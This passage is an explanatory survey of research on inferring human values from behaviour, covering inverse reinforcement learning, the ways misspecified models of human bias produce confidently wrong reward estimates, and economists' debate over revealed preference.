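Mindermann and Armstrong proved that, in any language that can express the necessary operations briefly, the degenerate explanations are close to the simplest and negating an explanation adds little complexity. They conjecture, but did not prove, that the explanation people would endorse is much more complex. The conjecture matters because, if it were false, a simplicity prior would give that explanation a fair share of the probability. They offer three arguments for it.

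The sensible explanation has to include a lot of detail about people's biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full planner would have to specify the size of this effect for each product and each person.

Judgements about rationality also depend on who makes them. Mindermann and Armstrong cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In a 1974 study of choices between gambles, people disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. An explanation based on one set of judgements therefore reflects the judge as well as the person observed.

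Philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer people's values from their behaviour, and haven't found one.

None of this settles the matter, because a person's policy is enormously complex too. The sensible explanation has to be more complex than the shortest program for the policy, not just complex. People's brains may really contain something like wants and something like planning, and the shortest program may work by simulating them. The degenerate explanations would then contain this program as well and be slightly longer than the sensible one.

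The better reply is that the sensible explanation specifies how large a mistake the person makes in each situation, and the policy doesn't. Someone might pay more for chocolate because it tastes better or because they saw an irrelevant number. The policy includes both payments but doesn't identify either as an error. There could still be a short procedure, not yet found, that recovers the errors from the policy. One peer reviewer of Mindermann and Armstrong's paper complained that the submitted version made a strong assumption here without justifying it, but later found their explanation convincing. The conjecture seems plausible, though the argument about the negated reward function doesn't depend on it.

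The theorems depend on the choice of language. Mindermann and Armstrong admit that someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is the single symbol 0 and every other explanation is extremely long. An explanation's complexity differs between two languages by at most a fixed amount, and in most uses of Occam's razor this difference stops mattering once there is enough evidence. Here, though, the explanations agree about all possible behaviour, so no amount of evidence can correct a bad choice of language. Choosing a language because it favours sensible explanations of people requires already having decided which explanations are sensible.

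Mindermann and Armstrong call decisions of this kind normative assumptions. They concern which reward functions people are likely to have, or what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and observations alone can't supply them.

### Looking inside the person

The theorems are about policies, which don't describe how a person chooses their actions. Two people might behave identically for different reasons, and their brains could show the difference.

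Mindermann and Armstrong illustrate this with a hand of poker between Alice and Bob. Alice holds very strong cards, which lose only if Bob has one particular pair. Bob has been betting confidently. Alice calls, matching his bet so that they compare cards. Her call fits two reward functions that are exact opposites in this hand. She may want money and think the odds favour her. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win a big pot, and think his confidence means he has the winning pair.

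If Alice were a computer program, an observer could read her code. In one version, the program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%. In the other, it estimates that chance from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 50%. Both versions call here, but it seems clear that the first one wants the money.

This works only if the parts of the program do what their names suggest, and the parts of a brain don't come with names. The blog post *Learning human preferences* distinguishes black-box knowledge of an agent, a complete map from inputs to outputs, from white-box access to the mechanism inside. White-box access to a brain would reveal which cells affect which others, but someone would still need to work out which activity represents "my chance of winning" and which represents "good".

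The brain may also have no part that corresponds to preferences. Christiano describes human decisions as the product of many interacting processes. If the smell of a pastry sets off one process and a resolution to eat well sets off another, somebody has to decide whether the machine should help the person get the pastry or resist it. Neuroscientists could describe both processes in full without answering that question.

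Still, knowledge of the brain would probably make the problem much smaller. The indifferent and anti-greedy planners are poor descriptions of how anyone's brain works, even if they predict the same actions. A learner that required its explanation to match the brain's mechanism could use evidence about the brain to reject them. It would then need normative assumptions mainly where several real processes compete.

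### How people read each other

People regularly infer each other's values without examining each other's brains. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) point out in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* that we can often tell what someone is trying to do even when they fail, and step in to help. Their system infers goals from both successful and unsuccessful actions. It can do this because its designers gave it a model of how people plan, in which they think ahead a little, act, and then plan again.

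Mindermann and Armstrong's theorems apply to human observers too. If people agree about what others want, and simplicity and observation can't produce that agreement, they must share some normative assumptions. In the poker game, for example, if Alice folds her losing hands and calls with her winning ones after seeing Bob's cards, everybody will say that she wants money. It is logically possible that she wants to lose to Bob but always acts like someone who wants to win. Nobody takes that possibility seriously, because we assume that people who want something will usually go for it when it's easy to get.

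Agreement between people makes the problem look more manageable, because a machine could take the shared assumptions from people instead of deriving them from nothing. Language models trained on human writing are one possible source. But agreement doesn't prove that the assumptions are correct, and the study of Americans and Indians suggests that people share them only in part. Mindermann and Armstrong hope that a few minimal assumptions will be enough and that the rest can be learned from data.

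### Learning the biases from data

Shah and colleagues tried to find out how few assumptions a learner can make in practice. They gave the learner a neural network that could represent many different planners and had it learn the planner from behaviour, without specifying which biases people have.

Their learner still had to assume that a demonstrator plans in the same way in similar environments, which allows it to combine evidence from many tasks. This assumption doesn't exclude the negated reward function, because a demonstrator could consistently act against their own goals in every task. So they added one of two further assumptions. In one version, the learner is given the demonstrator's rewards in some of the tasks, trains the planner on those, and then infers the rewards in the rest. The other version assumes that the demonstrator is close to optimal. The learner first trains the planner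 to imitate simulated optimal behaviour, then adjusts the planner and the rewards together to fit the real demonstrations.

They tested these methods on six kinds of simulated demonstrator moving around 14-by-14 grids with walls and seven squares that carried rewards or penalties. One kind was optimal, one looked only a few steps ahead, one overestimated how likely its moves were to go as intended, and one underestimated this. The other two valued immediate rewards too highly. One of them gave in to nearby temptations, and the other foresaw them and took a longer route to avoid them. Each kind also had a version with Boltzmann noise, making 12 in all, and the learner saw 8,000 demonstrations from each.

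Shah and colleagues measured how much of the possible reward a machine would obtain by planning with the inferred rewards, and how often the learner predicted the demonstrator's next move after the walls had changed. All the learners in this table used the neural network as their planner.

| How the learner got its planner | Share of possible reward, average of 12 demonstrators | Moves predicted, optimal demonstrator |
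|---|---|---|
| Assumed optimal choice | 67.0% | 61.3% |
| Assumed Boltzmann rationality | 79.7% | 59.8% |
| Learned it from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% | 62.0% |
| Started from optimal choice, then adjusted it | 86.4% | 63.6% |
| Learned it with no such start | 2.6% | 72.4% |

Learning the planner was better on average than assuming one. The learner in the last row, which had no initial training on optimal behaviour, predicted moves better than all the others. But the rewards it inferred worked well only with the planner it had learned, and were almost useless to a machine that planned in any other way. Mindermann and Armstrong's theorems would lead one to expect this, and it happened in an ordinary training run, without anybody deliberately constructing a degenerate explanation.

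When the demonstrator was optimal, the flexible, learned planners obtained between 86% and 89% of the possible reward, compared with 98.1% for a learner with an exact planning calculation. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss outweighs the benefit of learning the biases, at least until neural networks get better at planning.

That conclusion seems too pessimistic for noisy demonstrators. The exact calculation averaged about 96% for the six demonstrators without noise but only 48% for the six with it, while the learner with known rewards averaged 87% and 92%. People are surely noisy, so a learned planner may be worth using. But Shah and colleagues knew that most of their demonstrators were close to optimal because they had designed them. Nobody can check this for real people without already knowing what those people want.

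### People who are still learning

A person may also choose badly because they don't yet know what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who samples films of many genres before finding that they like thrillers most. A recommendation system that treated their early choices as informed ones would misjudge their taste. Earlier methods for inferring rewards from imperfect people mostly assume that the person's policy, or way of choosing, stays the same throughout the observations.

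Abdel Sadek and colleagues start with a weak assumption, that the person is a no-regret learner. After T choices, the person's total loss compared with always taking the best action a* is

Σ_t [R(a*) − R(a_t)] ≤ f(T)

where f(T) grows more slowly than T. The average loss per choice therefore shrinks towards zero, but the assumption doesn't specify how the person explores or which mistakes they make on the way.

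This is enough to find good actions. The observing machine can treat the person's most recent choice as the best one. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a machine that acts on these guesses loses at most 1 + f(T) in total, where f(T) covers the person's own loss and the 1 covers the first guess, when the machine has nothing to copy. With several states, the machine uses the person's last action in each state, and the total loss is at most the number of states plus f(T).

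However, the machine can't find out how much better the best action is. Suppose two newcomers each eat 10,000 lunches at the canteen. Both try the salad on the same 100 days and take the pastry on all the others. The pastry is worth 1 to both, but the salad is worth 0 to the first and 0.9 to the second. The first loses 100 in total and the second loses 10, so both satisfy the assumption if f(T) is the square root of T. Their records are identical, so any estimate of the salad's value must be wrong by at least 0.45 for one of them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that for every method of estimation, there is some no-regret learner for whom the error stays large however long the machine watches.

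This matters when the machine has to make a trade-off. If pastries became expensive, the newcomer who values the salad at 0.9 would happily switch to it, while the other would hate to.

An observer can infer the sizes of the rewards if people keep making mistakes in a known way. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also consider a person who follows the Boltzmann formula but uses their current estimates of the rewards instead of the true values. The estimates gradually approach the true rewards, but unlike the no-regret newcomers, the person continues to take the worse option sometimes.

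The machine can therefore use the same calculation as for the original hundred lunches. Early choices distort the result less as the machine observes more lunches. Suppose a newcomer with β = 1 chooses at random for 50 lunches and then learns that the pastry is worth 1.39 more to them than the salad. On average, the machine would estimate an advantage of 0.62 after 100 lunches, 1.30 after 1,000 and 1.38 after 10,000. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a method of this kind works for single repeated choices and for sequences of decisions. They conjecture that a machine can also come close to the person's eventual choice probabilities.

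The inference requires a known β and some way to fix the level of the rewards. Abdel Sadek and colleagues fix it by assuming that the sum of the rewards is known. The inference also depends on the person's remaining mistakes being Boltzmann noise. Someone who has fully learned what they like but gives in to temptation four days out of five would produce the same choice frequencies.

### Stating how far people fall short

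Kim and colleagues' method for demonstrators who are never optimal needs only the stated limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of optimal, not a description of their mistakes.

In the canteen example, suppose the values of the pastry and the salad add up to 1. A worker who takes the pastry 80% of the time falls short of the best choice by an average of 0.2 times the pastry's advantage if the pastry is better, and 0.8 times the salad's advantage if the salad is better. If the stated limit on this shortfall is 0.1, the pastry can be better by up to 0.5, or the salad by up to 0.125. If a colleague with the same tastes always takes the pastry and has a limit of 0.05, the salad can be better by at most 0.05. If we observed only the worker and the limit were 0.8, every pair of values would remain possible.

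Kim and colleagues prove that this approach can come close to the result of watching an optimal demonstrator. They ask how much the truly best policy could lose under any of the remaining reward functions. This loss is small if some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost like the best policy and their stated limits are low. It can also be small when nobody comes near the best policy, provided that every badly wrong reward function would break some demonstrator's limit. This requires low limits, since high ones rule out few reward functions.

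They also construct cases in which maximum-entropy IRL has a fixed error, while the error of their own method can be made arbitrarily small. Methods that look for the most probable reward function tend to give high rewards to whatever people do often, even when it isn't the best thing to do. A method based on ranking the demonstrators fails in a similar way.

All of this requires a limit on how far the demonstrators fall short of what they want. Their behaviour can't provide that limit, because measuring the shortfall requires knowing what they want. A supervisor's assessment might be good enough for a robot operator, but it is hard to say who could state the limit for a person's life as a whole.

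A limit that is too strict does more harm than one that is too loose. Suppose the worker values the salad 0.2 more than the pastry but usually gives in to temptation. Their true shortfall is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so a limit of 0.1 excludes their real values. Many other reward functions remain, most of them favouring the pastry, and the learner cannot detect from the record that it has excluded the right one.

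## How a slightly wrong model of people gives a confident wrong answer

A limit that is too strict leaves the learner unsure of what the worker wants. Most IRL methods assume much more than a limit, because their behaviour model gives a probability for every choice under every candidate reward function. If people don't choose that way, the model is misspecified, and each new observation can count as evidence against the true reward function, making the learner more certain of a wrong answer the longer it watches.

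### Lunches on impulse

Suppose the canteen worker grabs a pastry on impulse on 75% of days. On the other 25% they stop to think, and then they take the salad 80% of the time. Their overall share of pastries is

0.75 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.80

This is the same 80% as in the original record, so a learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality with β = 1 will again estimate that the pastry is worth 1.39 more than the salad. But if the considered choices show what the worker wants and follow the Boltzmann formula, the pastry's advantage is ln(0.2 / 0.8) = −1.39, which is the same size as the learner's estimate but has the opposite sign.

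| Lunches observed | Estimated advantage of the pastry | Standard error | Gap between the estimate and −1.39, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | +1.39 | 0.25 | 11 |
| 10,000 | +1.39 | 0.025 | 111 |
| 1,000,000 | +1.39 | 0.0025 | 1,109 |

After 10,000 lunches, the learner's 95% range runs from 1.34 to 1.44. With a range this narrow, it would calculate little benefit from asking the worker.

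The standard error of about 0.025 accurately measures how much the estimate would move if the same worker chose another 10,000 lunches and the learner analysed them in the same way. It doesn't include the chance that the Boltzmann formula describes the worker wrongly. Resampling the record, a common way to check an estimate's precision, would also give 0.025.

### Where the posterior ends up

The true value of −1.39 may have been among the learner's candidates from the start. The learner rejects it because, under the Boltzmann formula, someone with that preference would choose a pastry at only 20% of lunches. If +1.39 and −1.39 start out equally probable, then after ten lunches with eight pastries the learner assigns +1.39 about 4,000 times the probability of −1.39. After 100 lunches in the same proportions, the ratio is about 10 to the power 36.

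Statisticians measure how far a prediction is from the truth with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(p ‖ q) = Σ_a p(a) ln[p(a) / q(a)]

Here p(a) is the real probability of action a, and q(a) is the predicted one. The divergence is zero when the two agree for every action. After n observations, the odds of one candidate over another are roughly the prior odds multiplied by exp(n × the difference between their divergences). For the lunches, the divergence is 0 for +1.39 and 0.83 for −1.39, so each further lunch more than doubles the odds against the true value, −1.39.

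In general, the posterior concentrates on whichever candidate has the smallest divergence, even if none of them is right. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) proves this under certain conditions. In *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013) used examples to show that the result needs assumptions beyond the usual conditions.

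The posterior may also never settle on a single value. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that under certain conditions the posterior from a wrong model is eventually confined to a set that can contain more than one value. If the model is correct, the set contains only the true value.

For example, suppose a worker has no preference and takes each dish half the time, but the learner considers only +1.39 and −1.39. Both candidates are equally far from the truth. Each pastry multiplies the odds by four, and each salad divides them by four. Over 10,000 lunches, one dish will typically get ahead by about 100, which makes the odds about 10^60 to 1. The learner will be almost certain of a strong preference that doesn't exist, and if it watches for long enough, it will become just as certain of the opposite preference.

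Ambiguity has a different effect on a learner that reasons correctly. Suppose the learner knows that the worker sometimes acts on impulse but not how often. If m is the share of impulsive days and x is the pastry's advantage on the other days, the predicted share of pastries is

m + (1 − m) / (1 + exp(−x))

Many combinations of m and x give exactly 80%:

| Share of days on impulse (m) | Inferred advantage of the pastry (x) |
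|---|---|
| 0% | +1.39 |
| 10% | +1.25 |
| 50% | +0.41 |
| 60% | 0 |
| 75% | −1.39 |

This learner can't determine which dish the worker prefers, and observing more lunches won't help. Its uncertainty is justified, because the Boltzmann learner had the same data and got a precise answer only by assuming, without evidence, that m was zero.

### When a small error in the model stays small

Boltzmann rationality is a poor model of the worker who acts on impulse three days out of four. Researchers might hope to build a much more accurate model, but it will never be perfect, so they need to know whether a nearly correct model of people leads them to infer nearly correct rewards.

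Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved a discouraging theorem and an encouraging one. They describe each reward function by a list of parameters, θ. The person's true parameters are θ*, and the person follows the policy π*. The learner assumes that the person follows the policy π̃, and picks the parameters θ̃ that make the recorded actions most probable under π̃.

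The discouraging theorem applies whenever actions can vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel. Take any dataset, any assumed model and any ε above zero. There is then a possible person whose policy has a divergence of less than ε from the model in every state and under every reward function, but for whom

‖θ̃ − θ*‖² > ½ max ‖θ − θ′‖²

The left side is the squared error in the inferred rewards. The right side is half the largest squared distance between any two candidates, so the error is large. A run of unlikely actions can't explain it, because each recorded action is the one this person was most likely to take.

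In an example from the paper, someone chooses a number between 0 and 1, and θ determines whether high or low numbers are more rewarding. The learner sees one choice, exactly 1, and infers that θ is close to 1. In fact θ is close to 0, but the person enormously overvalues a tiny interval around 1. They would hardly ever choose a number in that interval, which keeps the divergence small, but the one recorded choice happens to fall there.

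Hong and colleagues call this construction adversarial. It requires a person who is biased at exactly the recorded actions, and a typical dataset from such a person would look quite different. The theorem rules out a guarantee based on small divergence alone, but it gives no reason to expect such people.

The encouraging theorem adds a condition called strong log-concavity. For every state and action, the logarithm of the action's probability must curve downwards as θ changes, with a curvature of at least some constant c > 0. If the person's real policy and the learner's model both meet this condition, then on average over datasets

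E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) E_s[D(π* ‖ π̃)]

The right side averages the divergence over the states the person visits, using their true rewards. Halving the divergence halves the bound on the squared error.

Suppose another worker acts on impulse on 5% of days and otherwise prefers the salad by only 0.05. This worker takes the pastry 51.3% of the time, so a Boltzmann learner infers that they prefer the pastry by 0.05. The divergence is only 0.0013. If all possible advantages lie between −1 and 1, both policies meet the condition with c of about 0.09, and the theorem limits the squared error to about 0.03, compared with an actual error of 0.01. The learner picks the wrong dish, but the worker loses only 0.05 per lunch when served it.

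Log-concavity roughly means that if an action becomes less likely as θ rises, it can't become more likely again. Hong and colleagues found a simple exception to this intuitive condition on a three-by-three grid. From the centre, going up is the best move if θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not if it is between 4 and 6. Someone who goes up might therefore have a low θ or a high one, and a small error in the model could move the estimate from one range to the other.

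The worker who acts on impulse on 75% of days breaks the condition too. However much they dislike pastries, they still take one at least 75% of the time, so the logarithm flattens out instead of curving further downwards. Hong and colleagues warn that anyone who relies on their limit when the condition fails could unknowingly get a catastrophically bad estimate. They also assume that a single set of rewards fits the data best, which is rarely true for sequences of decisions.

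They went on to work out how much divergence particular biases can cause. If the person's discount factor is γ* and the learner assumes γ̃, the divergence is at most

2 |A| R_max |γ̃ − γ*| / [(1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*)]

where |A| is the number of actions and R_max is the largest possible reward. A better estimate of γ therefore lowers the limit. But with four actions, rewards of up to 1 and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, the limit is 7.3, almost nine times the divergence for the worker who acts on impulse on 75% of days. A limit that loose is little comfort, although the real divergence may be far below it.

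### Which errors each behaviour model can tolerate

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) studied which errors in a learner's model of a person are harmless. Assuming unlimited data, they counted an error as harmless if the learner would still be sure to find a reward function with the right best policies, or with the right ranking of all policies.

| Learner's behaviour model | Harmless errors if only the best policies matter | Harmless errors if the ranking of all policies matters |
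|---|---|---|
| Optimal choice | None | None |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any error, if the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | Only a wrong β |
| Maximum entropy | Some, but with no simple description | Only a wrong β |

Boltzmann rationality does well in the middle column. The learner doesn't need to know why people make mistakes or which mistakes are most common, provided that people choose correctly more often than they make any particular mistake. If a worker takes the salad on 80% of their considered days, a Boltzmann learner will identify the salad as the better dish as long as fewer than 37.5% of days are impulsive.

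These results require the learner to have the right discount factor and transition probabilities. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that small errors in these values can cause large errors in how the learner ranks policies. Skalse and Abate had presumed in 2023 that the ranking errors would also be small. The 2024 paper measures how differently two reward functions rank policies on a scale from 0 to 1, where two reward functions with nothing in common are about 0.5 apart. If the discount factor is wrong by any amount, or the transition probabilities are wrong for even one action in one state, there is no guarantee that the learned reward function is less than 0.5 from the true one. Both results cover all three behaviour models in the table.

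Even a small error in the discount factor γ can make a learner badly wrong about what someone values. Suppose a loan brings a reward of 9,000 now and a penalty of 10,000 one step later. With γ = 0.9 these cancel exactly, but to someone with γ = 0.89 the loan is worth 100. A learner that knows the terms of the loan but assumes γ = 0.9 can explain this person's eagerness to borrow only by concluding that they enjoy borrowing itself, by 100. If the two discount factors differ by only 0.0001, the falsely inferred enjoyment falls to 1, but a loan a hundred times larger brings it back to 100. The theorem places no limit on the size of the rewards, so any error in γ, however small, can have this effect.

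A small error in the transition probabilities has a similar effect. Imagine a bet that wins or loses 1,000 with equal chances, so it is worth nothing on average. A learner that puts the chance of winning at 51% calculates that the bet is worth 20. If a person who knows the real odds is indifferent to the bet, the learner will infer that they dislike betting enough to offset that 20.

Few people face rewards and penalties that large and that finely balanced. But long delays also cause errors with more ordinary rewards. If someone with γ = 0.89 is indifferent between a reward of 1 now and a reward 50 steps later, the later reward must be 339. A learner that assumes γ = 0.9 will estimate it as 194.

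Researchers usually don't know γ to two decimal places. Skalse and Abate point out that published estimates of how people discount the future vary fairly widely. In their longer 2024 paper, they add that, according to a large body of research, people discount the near future more steeply than the distant future, in which case any single γ is wrong.

The results are less severe if the learner knows more about the rewards in advance. For example, if the person gets a reward from only one transition, such as reaching a goal, a wrong discount factor γ doesn't change which policies are best. But a learner that wrongly assumes such a simple reward function makes another modelling error.

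Skalse and Abate also criticise how Hong and colleagues measure errors in the rewards. Two reward functions can consist of nearly the same numbers but rank the options in opposite ways, like the preferences of +0.05 and −0.05 for the worker with a few impulsive days. Mistaking one for the other is a tiny error by Hong and colleagues' measure but the worst possible error on Skalse and Abate's scale, which doesn't depend on how much is at stake. Skalse and Abate accept that rewards so close to zero are unlikely, but they prove that setting a minimum size for reward functions doesn't solve the problem, because a reward function can contain large numbers that cancel out and leave only a tiny difference between the person's options.

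Neither measure is clearly better for every purpose. Being wrong about a preference of 0.05 does little harm in a canteen, but it might do serious harm when a machine optimises hard for the wrong side of a small preference over millions of decisions. The two groups' theorems are compatible. A small modelling error is safe under certain conditions and can be disastrous without them, so it matters a great deal whether those conditions hold for real people.

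### Experiments with known values

To measure how wrong an inferred reward is, researchers need to know the true one. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) explain in *Human irrationality* why this is so hard with real people. Experimenters can ask people what they want, but they then have to assume how the answers relate to people's values, and a wrong assumption would mislead them about the true reward. Chan and colleagues therefore simulated people with known rewards and biases.

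The experiment used 20 random MDPs, each with 10 states and 2 actions. Leaving any of three particular states earned a reward, and each of these three rewards had four possible values, giving 64 candidate reward functions. The learner saw 3, 15 or 30 steps of behaviour and calculated the posterior exactly. Its score was the log loss, −ln P(true reward function), where lower is better. A learner that kept equal probabilities for all 64 candidates would score ln 64 = 4.16.

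Some of the simulated people were too optimistic or too pessimistic, and some misjudged their control over events. Others cared too much about the near future, or judged an experience by its best moment. When the learner assumed Boltzmann rationality with β = 10 instead of the correct bias, it scored much worse, and in some cases it would have scored better by ignoring the behaviour and keeping its prior. In those cases it typically gave the true reward function a probability below the 1 in 64 it had started with.

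In one small grid example, a short-sighted person goes to a nearby reward because they don't look far enough ahead to notice a better one. The Boltzmann learner assumes they compared the two, so it infers that the distant reward can't be much better.

When the learner had the right model of a person's bias, the bias often helped it. Every type of bias except one, a distortion in how people perceive gains and losses, had some strength at which the learner inferred rewards more accurately than it could from a perfectly rational person. With 30 steps of behaviour, it learned most from an optimist.

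Chan and colleagues found the same effect in a simulated driving task with four candidate reward functions. When the driver planned 3, 5 or 7 steps ahead, the learner's log loss was 0.69, 0.82 or 1.38 respectively. Assigning equal probability to all four candidates would give a log loss of ln 4 = 1.39. The driver who planned 7 steps ahead always merged between two cars, whatever the rewards, so the learner found out almost nothing about them. The more short-sighted drivers sometimes went off the road to overtake, but only if they cared enough about speed, so their behaviour gave the learner more evidence about their rewards.

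In many cases the learner needed only a model with the right kind of bias, even if its strength was wrong. A learner that modelled someone as short-sighted but confused a limited planning horizon with steep discounting still did better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. These results make the worst-case theorems less worrying for small problems like these, and suggest that researchers should identify the main biases before trying to measure them precisely.

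Hong and colleagues tested whether small modelling errors cause small reward errors in practice. They used three 8-by-4 grids on which a simulated person could take a dangerous route to a goal worth 3 or stop at a safer waypoint worth 1. Moves slipped in an unintended direction 30% of the time. The learner had to infer only the value of the goal, choosing from 64 values between 1 and 4. The simulated people either underestimated the risk of slipping or discounted the future too steeply. In both cases, the reward error was small when the learner's model diverged only slightly from the person's behaviour, and it grew less than proportionally as the divergence increased.

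The results were similar in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The learner had to infer the pad's location from 10,000 observations. Some simulated pilots misjudged their engines, and others had not finished learning to fly.

In the test with real people, 10 volunteers played a simplified version. They tended not to account properly for gravity, and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a single policy to imitate all 10, then gave the learner a series of models ranging from near-optimal flying to this human policy. The closer the model was to the human policy, the more accurately the learner estimated the pad's position, and no small modelling error caused a large mistake.

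This is encouraging, but the test was easy. The learner had to infer only one number, so there was little room for the large, cancelling rewards in Skalse and Abate's examples. Each model in the series was also a direct mixture of near-optimal flying and the correct model of behaviour. Researchers trying to improve a model of people don't know the correct one, and they may fix one bias while making another worse.

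Later work has found both harmless and harmful cases. In the Boltzmann case that Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied, the effect of a newcomer's early mistakes fades, but the impulsive worker's lunch choices remain just as misleading, even after 10,000 lunches. The fixed errors that Kim and colleagues found in maximum-entropy IRL are closer to the impulsive worker's case.

### Why good predictions are not enough

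Machine learning researchers usually test a model on data that it hasn't seen. Suppose the Boltzmann learner fits its estimate to 8,000 of the lunches and predicts the other 2,000. It predicts pastries at 80% of those lunches, and the actual share is about 80%, so it passes the test.

The test can't detect the error because nobody observes the reward function directly, and an error in it can cancel an error in the behaviour model.

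A learner that understands someone's values better can even predict their behaviour worse. Suppose a gardener waters tomato plants for 99 days and picks the tomatoes on day 100. One learner thinks the gardener enjoys watering, and gives watering a 99% probability every day, including the last. Another correctly infers that the gardener wants tomatoes, and predicts the harvest with certainty. But it overestimates how often the gardener forgets to water, so it gives watering only a 94% probability on each of the first 99 days.

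The logarithm of the probability of the whole summer is 99 ln 0.99 + ln 0.01 = −5.6 for the first learner and 99 ln 0.94 = −6.1 for the second. The wrong account makes the summer 1.7 times as probable as the other account does, and after ten identical summers the ratio is about 190. If a neighbour then offered a basket of ripe tomatoes in June, a machine that acted on the wrong account would turn it down and leave the gardener to do the watering.

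The gardener's goal changes the prediction on only one day in a hundred, so a small error about routine behaviour can outweigh the evidence from that day. Long-term goals often change few predictions, because people spend most of their time on the steps that lead to them. Letting the second learner estimate the rate of forgetting from the data would solve the problem here, but the designer would first have to realise that this part of the model was wrong.

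### How to look for the error

The most direct check is to change the situation so that the suspected mistake is harder to make. If the canteen moves the pastries behind the counter, the worker has to ask for one and can no longer grab it on impulse. They will then take the salad about 80% of the time, while the Boltzmann learner still predicts 20%. If they take four salads in the next five lunches, that should count as strong evidence against the learner's model, which gives four or more salads a probability of only 0.7%.

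Other changes would not reveal the error. If the canteen moved to another building but kept the same counter, the worker would keep grabbing pastries and the learner's predictions would stay accurate. Some mistakes persist in every situation an experimenter can arrange, so no change of environment will reveal them.

A learner can also look for patterns in its errors. Suppose the worker grabs a pastry whenever the queue is long, and the observer has recorded its length. The worker would then have a pastry at all 7,500 lunches with a long queue but at only 500 of the 2,500 with a short one. The fitted model predicts a pastry 80% of the time in both groups, so it is plainly wrong. Skalse and Abate mention a 2021 study by Orsini and colleagues that detected differences of this general kind between human behaviour and data simulated with the standard models.

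However, a flexible reward function can make the pattern disappear. If the learner can assign a different reward to pastries when the queue is long, it will conclude that the worker loves pastries in long queues, and the model will fit again. As Skalse and Abate note, any policy that takes every action with some probability fits the Boltzmann formula exactly under some reward function. A learner with a separate reward for every action in every state therefore can't detect from behaviour in a single environment that people aren't Boltzmann rational. Researchers can keep the errors visible by limiting the reward function to a few features, but the limits might exclude the person's real values.

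In Skalse and Abate's worst cases, the inferred reward function reproduces the person's policy perfectly, so there are no prediction errors to examine. They recommend that researchers inspect the learned rewards themselves, combine IRL with other kinds of data, and develop methods that tolerate misspecification. A large reward for borrowing money, for example, should make a researcher suspicious even if the predictions are perfect.

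Another option is to fit several behaviour models and compare the results. For the lunches, a Boltzmann model and a model with 75% impulsive days fit equally well but imply opposite preferences, so the canteen has reason not to act on either. If several quite different models all imply a preference for the same dish, the canteen can be more confident in serving it.

Agreement between models is reassuring only if they don't share the same wrong assumption. A Boltzmann model, an impulse model and a model of short-sighted planning might all assume that the worker knows the salad is fresh. If the worker is afraid that it has spoiled, all three could lead to the wrong conclusion that the worker dislikes salad.

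## When people's choices differ from what they value on reflection

A model that allows for impulsive lunches can reverse the learner's conclusion from pastry to salad, but only because someone decided to count only the worker's considered choices. Nothing in the record of lunches supports that decision. An estimated reward function might describe what the worker tends to choose or what the worker would stand by after thinking it over, and a machine meant to help the worker has to distinguish between the two. Economists have argued about this distinction since the 1930s.

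### What a choice reveals

In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed building the theory of consumer demand on purchases alone, with no claims about satisfaction. If a shopper buys basket A when they could have afforded basket B, they reveal a preference for A. Samuelson required only that the shopper be consistent, which means not buying B on another day when A is affordable. Economists later proved that if someone's choices also avoid longer cycles, some utility function fits them all, though in this theory the function only summarizes the choices.

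A summary of people's choices is enough to predict sales. But economists often also assume that people are better off with what they choose. A value learner makes the same assumption when it uses a reward estimated from people's choices to decide how to help them.

Amartya Sen used the prisoner's dilemma in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973) to object to reading people's preferences from their choices. Each of two prisoners gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither confesses than if both do. Suppose both keep silent because they think it is wrong to betray a partner. An observer who reads their preferences from this choice will conclude that silence suits each of them best, although each could have shortened their own sentence by confessing.

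In a later essay, *Rational Fools* (1977), Sen tells a story about two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy invites the second to choose, and is annoyed when he takes the large apple. The second boy asks which one he would have taken, and the first says the small one. The second replies that he has nothing to complain about, since that is the apple he got. The first boy would have chosen the small apple only out of politeness, but a learner that had watched him choose it would infer that he preferred it and keep giving him small apples.

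The philosopher Daniel Hausman adds that choices can rest on false beliefs, as when Romeo takes poison because he thinks Juliet is dead. Hausman defines a preference as a person's comparison of the options in light of everything they care about. Even a correctly inferred preference may be a poor guide to a person's welfare, because people can be badly informed or care more about something other than their own welfare. Habitual choices are also weaker evidence of preference, since someone who has bought the same newspaper for 20 years may never have compared it with another.

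Many economists accept these cases but still trust choices more than what people say they want. Telling an interviewer that you love documentaries takes almost no effort, while watching one takes up an evening. Paternalism is also a danger, because an analyst who can dismiss choices as mistakes may replace people's tastes with the analyst's own.

In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel use people's choices to judge which options are better for them, while allowing that some choices are plainly mistakes. When American visitors to Britain look left and step in front of a car coming from the right, their choice doesn't show that they enjoy the danger. Bernheim and Rangel describe each choice by the options on offer and by its "ancillary conditions", such as timing or wording, which may affect what people pick but shouldn't affect how good the options are.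 They call one option unambiguously better than another if the person never picks the second when both are available, whatever the ancillary conditions.

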